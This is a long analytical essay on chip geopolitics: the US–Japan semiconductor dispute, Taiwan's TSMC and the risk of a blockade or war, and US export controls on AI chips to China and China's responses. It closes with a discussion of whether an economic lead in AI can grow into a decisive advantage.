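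Sales figures can also make the American decline look larger than it was. The Cato Institute notes that its figures cover only companies that sell chips to others, which excludes IBM, because IBM used its chips in its own computers. IBM was the world's largest producer in the mid-1980s, with output reputedly almost 25% greater than that of NEC, the next largest. DRAM, which received most of the attention, was only 7% of the American semiconductor market in 1985.

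In 1986 Japan agreed to stop "dumping" chips, or selling them abroad at unfairly low prices, and to help foreign firms win 20% of its own chip market within five years. In March 1987 President Ronald Reagan decided that Japan had broken the agreement and announced 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. It was the first American retaliation of this kind against Japan since the Second World War. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992.

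The agreement also hurt Americans who used chips. DRAM prices rose sharply in 1988 as demand for computers recovered, and in 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a group to oppose the agreement. They got the anti-dumping rules removed in 1991. A government that protects its chip makers can therefore slow the spread of computers through the rest of its economy.

American firms regained the lead in total chip sales in the early 1990s. The Heritage Foundation asks in *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* how much of this was due to the agreement and how much to good business decisions. The decisions seem at least as important. Intel gave up DRAM in 1985 and concentrated on microprocessors, which customers could not easily replace with a competitor's. Japanese firms also faced new competition from South Korea. By 2002 Samsung was the largest DRAM maker and the American firm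 Micron was second, according to The Globalist's *Memory Loss* (2002).

### Why Japan did not become the leading power

Many people had expected Japan's industrial success to change the ranking of states. The sociologist Ezra Vogel published *Japan as Number One* in 1979. In 1989 the politician Shintaro Ishihara wrote that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. In 1991 George Friedman and Meredith LeBard published *The Coming War with Japan*. There was no war, and Japan's economy entered a long period of slow growth.

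Ding thinks the computer was the important technology, and that using computers mattered more than making their parts. Ding told The New Bazaar that Japan had at one point narrowed its productivity gap with the United States from about 70% to 5%, but that industries such as services did less well than its famous exporters. Computers spread faster through the American economy than through Japan's. Ding thinks education was one reason. Japan's ministry tried to control what universities taught in software engineering and to build a few centres of excellence, while American universities could change their own courses.

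David Kang, a scholar of international relations, gives a simpler explanation in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, which is that Japan had too few people. Kang puts its population in the 1990s at about a third of America's, so Japan would have needed three times America's output per person to match its total output. China, with about four times America's population, needs a quarter of America's output per person. Kang also blames Japanese politics and general complacency. Japan's economy grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. At 3% a year, it would have reached about $11 trillion by 2019 instead of $6.2 trillion.

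Ding replies that population is a poor measure of power because a state with many people must spend more on welfare and internal security. He prefers a measure that combines the size of an economy with its efficiency. Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level in the early 1990s, and its total output reached 71%. China's total output is now about 65% of the American level, which puts it further behind the United States than Japan was at its peak, and it is even further behind in efficiency.

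Kang's figure for Japan's population is too low. The United States had about 250 million people in 1990, so Japan had half as many, as Ding says. But Ding's own figures are inconsistent, because a country with half of America's population and 85% of its output per person would have about 43% of its total output, not 71%. The 71% fits market exchange rates in the mid-1990s, when the yen was unusually strong, while the 85% seems to adjust for Japan's higher prices. If output is adjusted for prices in both Japan and China, the comparison favours Kang, because Japan never reached half of American output and China is already ahead of the United States.

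Japan's smaller population explains why it would have stayed second in total output even if its workers had become as productive as Americans, but not why their productivity stopped catching up. Ding's theory might explain that, though Japan also had a property crash and a banking crisis in the 1990s, and its workforce began to shrink.

Wei and Solingen see Japan as strong support for Ding, since leading-sector theory predicted a change of rank that never happened. Japan's case is good evidence that a lead in chips isn't enough to come first, but weaker evidence that diffusion decided the ranking, because Japan, unlike China, was too small to come first either way. Kang adds that, by Ding's own account, 78% of Chinese growth from 1978 to 2007 came from higher efficiency rather than from more workers and machines. If so, China may have a better chance of catching up than critics of Asian growth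 used to think.

Unlike China, Japan relied on the United States for its defence and had no nuclear weapons, so the dispute over chips remained about trade.

### How Taiwan came to make the most advanced chips

Morris Chang had run the worldwide chip business of Texas Instruments before Taiwan's government recruited him in 1985. Two years later he founded TSMC. The government provided about 48% of the money, and the Dutch company Philips contributed cash and technology in return for a stake of about 28%. Chang planned TSMC as a foundry that would sell no chips of its own, so a designer could hand over its plans without helping a competitor.

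This suited people who had a good design but could not afford a factory. Nvidia, founded in 1993, never built one. As factories became more expensive, even established chip makers gave them up, as AMD did in 2009. Around the turn of the century, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced logic chips of the time. By 2020, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still trying to make the most advanced ones.

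Irwin describes how chip makers reduce their costs through experience, so the firm with the largest total output tends to have an advantage. The same effect that had hurt the Soviet Union helped TSMC, which combined orders from hundreds of designers and got more practice than almost any company could get from its own products. From 2014, Apple's phones gave TSMC a large, regular order for its newest process. Intel fell behind a few years later after long delays with its own new process.

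A great power can lose control of a vital input without losing a contest to another great power. American designers chose TSMC because it was cheaper and eventually better. This left them dependent on Taiwan, an island of 23 million people that the government in Beijing claims as part of China and has not ruled out taking by force. South Korea, which makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, also has a hostile nuclear-armed neighbour and, like Taiwan, relies on American protection.

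### Do the factories protect Taiwan?

The journalist Craig Addison called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" in 2000, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase in a *Foreign Affairs* article in 2021. The argument is that China would suffer badly if the factories stopped, since it spends more on imported chips than on crude oil in most years and buys many of them from Taiwan. The United States and its allies would suffer too, which gives them a reason to protect the island.

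However, Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC. The island's chip factories can make a war more expensive, but they don't settle the dispute that would cause it. If Chinese leaders decided that Taiwan was about to become permanently independent, they might accept a very large economic loss to prevent it. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite threats of heavy sanctions.

Others worry that the factories give China a reason to invade. In 2022 Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a Chinese state research centre, said that China must seize TSMC if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that year that an invader could not run the plants, because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, software and repairs. Liu was probably right, which makes capturing the plants a poor reason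 for war. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan should threaten to destroy the plants itself if China invaded. This would remove the plants as a reason to invade, but it would not deter a government that wanted the island for other reasons.

China might also attack Taiwan to deny its chips to others. This is more plausible if American export controls already stop China from buying the best chips, because China would then lose less than the United States from their destruction. But Taiwan also makes many ordinary chips that China can still buy, and a war would disrupt much more than the chip trade.

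I think the second half of the shield argument is weaker than it looks, because an interest in preventing a war is not necessarily a reason to fight one. Once an invasion began, the factories would probably stop whether or not the United States joined in. American leaders would need another reason to fight, such as their alliance with Japan or their wish to keep China's navy out of the Pacific. The plants might survive a blockade undamaged, however, in which case ending it quickly would restore chip production. A blockade could also halt production quickly, since Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy and keeps only a couple of weeks' supply of natural gas.

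### What a blockade or a war would cost

Bloomberg Economics published estimates in January 2024 for the first year of each.

| Loss of output in the first year, % | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40 | 12.2 |
| China | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| United States | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| World | 10.2 | 5 |

The war would cost the world about $10 trillion, and the blockade about half as much. In 2022 the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, but it left out sanctions and many of the later effects, so its figure is closer to a minimum. All these figures come from models of events that have never happened and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

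Chips account for a large part of the loss, partly because nobody could replace the factories quickly. The Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association estimated in 2021 that rebuilding Taiwan's foundry capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

Bloomberg estimates that China would lose more than twice as large a share of its output as the United States would. This supports the claim that war would be economically irrational for China, but it doesn't show how large a loss Chinese leaders would accept to gain Taiwan.

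### How much production has moved

TSMC's first factory in Arizona began volume production in late 2024. It makes 4-nanometre chips. The number is a name for a generation of technology, and smaller numbers are newer. A second factory should make 3-nanometre chips from 2027. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona and expects the site eventually to have about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips. Intel began making its own chips of roughly the 2-nanometre generation in Arizona in 2025.

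Japan and Europe are further behind. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, which opened in 2024, makes older chips for cars and cameras. In February 2026 TSMC said it planned to make 3-nanometre chips at a second plant there. Rapidus, a new company backed by the Japanese government, made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. TSMC's plant in Dresden will make older chips, so the most advanced factory in the European Union is Intel's in Ireland.

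In 2024 the Boston Consulting Group and the trade association forecast that the American share of manufacturing capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres would rise from zero in 2022 to 28% in 2032. Japan would have about 5% and Europe 6%, while Taiwan's share would fall from 69% to 47%. The forecast came before TSMC's latest promises, so the American share could be higher. But Epoch AI's 2026 estimate puts most of TSMC's advanced production in Taiwan. Early chips from Arizona also had to be flown there for packaging, so the American plant could not yet have replaced the Taiwanese ones on its own.

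### Would moving the factories make war more likely?

Moving chip factories out of Taiwan would make a war less damaging to the United States and its allies. In Powell's model of bargaining, a smaller shift in power can cause a war if the war does less damage. If war destroyed 30% of what the two sides were fighting over, the chance of winning would have to shift suddenly by 43 percentage points to cause one. If it destroyed 20%, a shift of 25 points would be enough.

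In the model, lower costs affect the two sides in the same way, but here they would not. Factories in Arizona would do little for China, which would still lose its trade with rich countries and might not be able to buy the chips made there. Most of the effect on China would therefore depend on what it expected the United States to do.

An American government with its own supply of chips would have less reason to stop a blockade of Taiwan, which might encourage China to try one. But it could also fight for longer, so its threats might be easier to believe. I think the first effect is somewhat more likely to matter in a blockade, where the chips are a direct reason to intervene. In an invasion, the two effects might roughly cancel out.

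Neither effect should be large for some years, since losing half the world's most advanced production would still be a disaster. If Chinese leaders expected American interest in Taiwan to fade as the factories moved, they would have a reason to wait, which would lower the risk now and raise it in the 2030s.

Taiwan's government has an interest in slowing the change. Its policy is to keep TSMC's factories abroad at least one generation behind those at home. If it can maintain this policy under American pressure, production of the newest chips, which AI developers want most, will be the last to move abroad.

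## American chip controls and China's response since 2022

Foreign chip factories, including those in Taiwan and South Korea, depend on American software and machinery, so the US Commerce Department claims authority over the chips they make with these tools. Since October 2022 it has used that authority to limit how much computing power China can get.

### Weaker chips for the Chinese market

The American rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to export to China any chip with both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, so Nvidia cut its exchange speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result to China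 as the A800. It did the same with its faster H100, which became the H800.

In October 2023 the department dropped the exchange-speed test, which brought both chips under the rule. Nvidia then designed the H20. It had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, but plenty of fast memory, which helps in running a trained model.

These limits applied to individual chips, so a buyer could partly make up for weaker chips by buying more. Nvidia later wanted to sell China the B30A, which had half the performance of its flagship B300 at half the price. A customer would have lost little by buying two B30As instead of one B300. According to the Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), the B30A would have been more than 12 times as powerful as the H20.

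The 2022 rule also covered machines for making advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions in 2023. In August 2023 Huawei, the telecommunications company that also designs China's leading AI chips, released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor. SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made the processor on older lithography machines. Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* treats the phone as proof of Chinese determination, though the manufacturing method was costly and reportedly produced many faulty chips.

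In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted more chipmaking machines and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory. By then Huawei had obtained chips that another Chinese designer had ordered from TSMC, 2 million or more by outside estimates. In January 2025 the bureau told foundries to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless the designer had approval or other checks showed otherwise.

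The Biden administration's last big step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and new controls on closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), one apparent aim was to concentrate the training of the largest models in the United States and countries it trusted. Allies and chip companies objected. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

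### Licences for the H20 and the H200

The Trump administration had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China a month earlier, even though Nvidia had designed it to comply with the existing rules (CSIS, *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*). That summer the administration allowed sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Security experts and former officials called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter quoted by Phenomenal World (2025). Chinese regulators then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

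In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has six to seven times the processing performance of the H20. The administration argued that this would increase American chip makers' market share while preserving the American lead in hardware, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January, and officials review each license application separately.

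Under the text in the Federal Register, sellers could ship to China no more than half as much of a product as American customers bought. They also had to show that they were not making American customers wait or diverting foundry capacity from them. Chinese recipients had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, and each shipment had to pass tests before leaving the United States. Because the chips travelled through American territory, the government could collect a 25% tariff on them (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

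The volume limit went some way towards controlling China's total compute, which AI Frontiers recommends instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind. But the limit applied to each product separately. It would also have tightened automatically as American customers moved to newer chips and bought fewer H200s.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but she did not explain why.

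### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies could also get Nvidia's best chips without a licence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, looks for smuggling in public trade statistics. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of the gap arises because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is therefore included in China's figures for imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China.

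The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the average declared value of a server coming through Malaysia or Indonesia was $350,000–450,000, and few servers cost that much unless they contain AI chips. Using only public statistics, Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

Data sold by SemiAnalysis suggest that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, but outsiders cannot check that figure. This is more power than the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2, uses, although older chips do less work per watt. Public statistics show that smuggling was a large business, but not exactly how large.

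The US controls applied to shipping chips, not renting them, so a Chinese developer could legally use thousands of Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew attention to the practice in the summer of 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the Commerce Department was mapping the rentals by August.

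In early November Nvidia imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, also reported that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million, which suggests that the controls were hard to avoid.

### The Megaspeed case and the rule of 16 November 2026

Diversion became a political scandal that month, when leaks revealed a relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer got in touch. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites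 three people with knowledge of the matter who said the head of the export control office had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after hearing from senior government officials. That day, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In early December Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies and the Chinese military hold $10 billion worth of restricted chips.

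The new rule appeared between the resignation and the reinstatement. It requires a licence to export or move AI chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies "significant" computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s or 200 B300s and a tiny fraction of Colossus 2's capacity. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them. Existing suppliers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

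The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for American-owned users. It makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign foundries and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that one expert said he had never seen this happen.

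Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for data centres there. One gap they identify is that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### What China can make for itself

Huawei designs its Ascend AI chips, and SMIC makes most of their processors. TSMC can produce more than 11 times as many wafers on its processes below 7 nanometres as Huawei and SMIC can at 7 nanometres, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026).

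The number of Ascends that capacity could produce depends mainly on the share of chips that work and the share of wafers that go to AI instead of phones. In Rhodium Group's low case for 2027, 25% of the wafers go to AI and Huawei has enough processors for about 1.2 million Ascends. In the high case, half the wafers go to AI, half the chips work, and Huawei has enough processors for more than 6 million. Because output is proportional to both shares, the low case implies that about a fifth of the chips work.

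Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. In June 2026 David Feith, a former White House official, told Congress that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, six million of Huawei's Ascend chips would provide as much compute as roughly one million of Nvidia's. Feith also cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1–2% of the American figure of 6.89 million.

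Memory may limit China more than processors do. China can no longer legally import high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Huawei's stockpile will run out. The Chinese company CXMT planned to start mass-producing the HBM3 generation in 2026, four years after foreign makers introduced it, but Rhodium Group calls its ability to do so unproven. In ordinary memory, CXMT is only two to three years behind the leaders, and its share of world capacity has risen from 10% to more than 16% since 2024.

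China has also made progress with chip-making machines, except for lithography. Its five largest toolmakers' sales grew by an average of 36% a year over the seven quarters after mid-2024, while the five leading foreign firms' sales in China fell by 3% a year. Foreign suppliers still have about three quarters of the market.

China's largest chip toolmaker, Naura, makes almost every kind of chipmaking machine except lithography machines. In early 2025, engineers in Shenzhen reportedly finished a prototype that generates extreme ultraviolet light, but they had not made working chips with it by the end of that year. In November 2026, the industry expert Xiang Ligang still called the most advanced lithography machines a bottleneck, according to an article in the state-owned Global Times, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

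SMIC's total capacity was 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month in September, up about 10% in a year, according to the same article. Most of that capacity is for older kinds of chip, so the figure is a poor measure of SMIC's capacity to make AI chips.

A shortage of chips, not electricity, limits China's computing capacity. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice the American figure. Huawei's systems need about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same work, so those data centres would be equivalent to about 110 gigawatts running Nvidia systems. That would still be enough to match American compute if China had the chips.

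Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, illustrates the shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated in November that the site had computing capacity equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### How large the compute gap is

Estimates of the overall gap between the United States and China are much smaller than the gap in chip production. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. The writer Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Epoch AI's April 2025 shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China imply a ratio of five to one.

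If China had only its own chips, and Huawei made 1–2% as much compute as the United States each year, the United States would have far more than seven or nine times China's compute. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, supply some of the rest, but most of it must come from foreign chips that Chinese companies bought before the rules tightened, bought under licence, smuggled or rented.

Licensed sales alone, at $2.4 billion, would amount to about 80,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, equivalent to perhaps 20,000–35,000 B300s. A year of sales at that rate would have added about as much compute as Huawei's entire estimated output in 2026.

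The trend in production also favours the United States, at least for now. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it describes as very aggressive. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Rhodium Group's high case of 6 million Huawei chips in 2027 would raise the 2027 share to about 3%.

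### China's own controls

China cannot make the best chips, but it refines most of the minerals that chip factories and data centres use. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, partly in response to American chip controls. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which is used in the glass core of fibre-optic cable. A rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary server rack.

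Rare earths gave China much more leverage. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven of them in response to American tariffs, and some foreign car factories soon stopped work because they ran out of rare-earth magnets. In late September the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October China announced that anyone in the world would need its permission to sell a magnet, or a product containing one, if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up 0.1% or more of it. Nearly all these magnets contain one or the other, and China refines almost all of both metals.

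Rhodium Group doubts China could have enforced its new rule everywhere, but thinks the threat of selective enforcement may have been enough. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At the end of October he and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. China suspended the rule for a year, and the United States suspended its extension of the Entity List for the same period.

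In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on technology in which it is strong. A draft list covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a listed model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt.

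China's Commerce Ministry said the draft would leave most AI technology free to export and was partly meant to prevent misuse. Until the ministry settles the final list, companies must register exports of listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft would do little to reduce foreign access to Chinese models for now, but it would give the government a legal basis to restrict them later.

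### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group compares two paths American policy could take. It measures the compute gap as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese companies, wherever it is located.

Under negotiated access, the United States lets Chinese companies rent American chips only through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it stops these rentals and withdraws the H200 licences. Both policies require the United States to end smuggling and unregulated renting, which it has not yet managed to do.

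| American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement doubles the ratio of American to Chinese companies' compute in 2027, from 6 to 12. If the American total is the same either way, the foreign chips that enforcement cuts off would have supplied about half of Chinese companies' compute that year. China's own production affects the 2030 ratio more than American policy affects the 2027 ratio, and the 2030 results range widely.

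Critics of the controls would object that American policy affects Chinese production, since a company that cannot rent Nvidia chips has to buy Huawei's. The table allows a rough check of this objection. Under negotiated access, China has 20% as much compute as the United States in 2030 if Chinese production is weak and 33% if it is strong. Under strict enforcement, the figures are 6% and 20%. Even if strict enforcement guaranteed strong Chinese production and negotiated access guaranteed weak production, China would have 20% under either policy. On these figures, strict enforcement cannot leave the United States with a smaller lead in 2030 than negotiated access would, and it gives a larger one in 2027.

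The argument that controls backfire therefore has to rest on what happens after 2030, on benefits other than the size of the lead, or on different figures. The scenarios could be wrong about how fast Chinese factories improve. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled mixture of the two policies is more likely than either in pure form, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will keep the government from committing to one.

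### Buying time or losing leverage

The strongest argument for the controls depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Parrack argues that compute becomes more valuable as recursive self-improvement gets closer, because a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments. It could also run more AI workers throughout its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. A lead of a few years in compute might then become a lasting technological, economic and military lead.

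In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) likewise see a narrow window in which democracies can pull ahead. Anthropic adds that if AI is dangerous enough for American developers to slow down, they can reasonably do so only if China slows down too.

Controls could also limit the spread of AI inside China by leaving the country without enough machines to run it. The government wants 70% of the economy and public services to use AI by 2027, and running AI agents at that scale would need many more data centres. Xiang thinks China could nevertheless match or beat the United States in making practical AI cheap and widely available.

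Huang has argued the opposite for years, calling it "a disservice to our country" to give up the Chinese market. Companies that use Nvidia chips write their software for those chips, which makes switching expensive. If they can't get Nvidia chips, they rewrite their software for Huawei's products and pay Huawei to improve them. Britain's ban on exporting machinery similarly gave Belgian machine-makers customers they might otherwise have lost to British firms.

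American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* points out that controls also impose costs on American companies and are hard to enforce against subsidiaries and intermediaries. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that scarcity may push Chinese engineers to get more out of each chip, citing DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that nearly matched the reasoning of an OpenAI model in early 2025.

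ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* attributes the disagreement over chip controls mainly to different expectations about when AI will become decisive. If that happens within two or three years, China has too little time to replace American chips, but if it takes twenty, China will probably have replaced them by then. Nobody can know the timing in advance, though some of the other claims are easier to test.

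DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems. The company reported training R1's base model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule and which remained legal to sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers were very efficient, but their success is stronger evidence about the first rule's loophole than about the later rules.

The machinery figures are better evidence that controls speed up self-reliance. The memory maker YMTC turned to Chinese toolmakers after the United States put it on the Entity List in 2022, and reportedly now gets more than half of its tools from them. But it makes a type of storage chip that needs little advanced lithography. China had also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and set up its first big state investment fund for chips in 2014. The controls seem to have sped up the switch to Chinese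 suppliers where those firms already had a workable product. So far, they have done much less to speed it up in lithography and high-bandwidth memory, the two things an advanced AI chip needs most.

It is also difficult to separate a shortage of chips from a shortage of money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. American companies would have more compute even without controls. Rhodium Group finds that American spending on data centres rose from five times Chinese spending in 2022–23 to ten times in 2025. The gap may have grown partly because Chinese companies couldn't buy the chips they wanted. The $2.8 million black-market rack is more direct evidence that some of them had the money but couldn't get enough chips.

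The argument that chip sales give the United States leverage over China holds only if China keeps buying, and in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 as soon as Washington allowed them. The later H200 sales suggest that Chinese companies still wanted better chips when they could get them.

Using chips as a bargaining tool is also in tension with enforcing the controls strictly. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's access to chips, and to give up the throttling in exchange for a slowdown on both sides. But a threat to cut off supply works best while chips are still flowing, so stricter enforcement now leaves the government with less to threaten, though it could still offer to relax the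 controls.

The effect of the controls should become clearer over the next two years. If CXMT makes large quantities of HBM3 and Huawei makes nearly 6 million Ascends in 2027, the controls will have delayed China less than their supporters hoped. If both companies fall well short and Chinese developers lose access to foreign data centres, those developers' compute should fall far behind, as in the strict scenario with weak production.

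### Whether mutual dependence has restrained either side

The Busan truce is the best evidence that fear of retaliation has restrained both governments. Each gave up a measure it had announced within the previous five weeks because the other could have done serious damage in return. This fear has also affected American policy since then. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories. Without maintenance and spare parts, those machines would gradually fail. The bill has become a source of tension in talks with China, which could respond by restricting tungsten, molybdenum or magnets.

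The two governments have mostly postponed the measures most likely to cause immediate shortages, but they have continued to tighten other controls. The United States issued the November rule only days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and China's Commerce Ministry protested the next day that the rule disrupted supply chains.

Unlike the oil that the United States and its allies cut off from Japan in 1941, the chips China already has will keep working for years. A stricter embargo would therefore slow China's growth without disabling what it has built, and would give its leaders less reason to attack quickly than Japan's leaders had. Having those chips would reassure Chinese leaders much less if they came to believe that a few years of slower growth would permanently decide the ranking of the great powers.

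The United States and China are each trying to end the dependence on the other that restrains them. The International Energy Agency estimates that a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average to open, so China will probably keep much of its leverage until the end of the decade. American leverage from advanced chips will probably last at least until Chinese factories can use Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in production.

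## Whether an economic lead in AI can last: the argument from 2014 to now

Chip controls may extend the United States' lead in computing power by a few years. How much those years matter depends on whether a lead in AI tends to grow or shrink over time.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most extreme possibility, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. He thought that whether anyone would get one depended mainly on how quickly AI went from human level to far beyond it. In past races for important technologies, such as the hydrogen bomb and the satellite, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. If the change in AI took decades, several projects would probably go through it together, but if it took days or weeks, the first project might finish before the second had begun.

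*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, applied the idea to the United States and China. He argued that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because in that time AI might go from roughly human ability to well beyond it. He also thought economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year. If the leader's economy grew by 30% a year and an equally large rival's by 3%, the leader's would be about ten times the size of the rival's after a decade.

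Aschenbrenner thought China could overtake the United States by building more data centres and stealing the algorithms. He expected electricity to limit the largest projects more than chips would. So far, chips have limited China much more than electricity has.

### Why a lead might grow

Tom Davidson examined the economic route to dominance in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by outgrowing everyone else, without attacking anyone or breaking an international rule. Davidson leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop it, and he calls the conclusions tentative.

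When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one today, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

AGI, together with capable robots, might change this. A country could use its output to build more computers and robots, which would act as additional workers and produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. In Davidson's model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. For example:

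dx/dt = 0.05x², so x(t) = x₀ ÷ (1 − 0.05x₀t)

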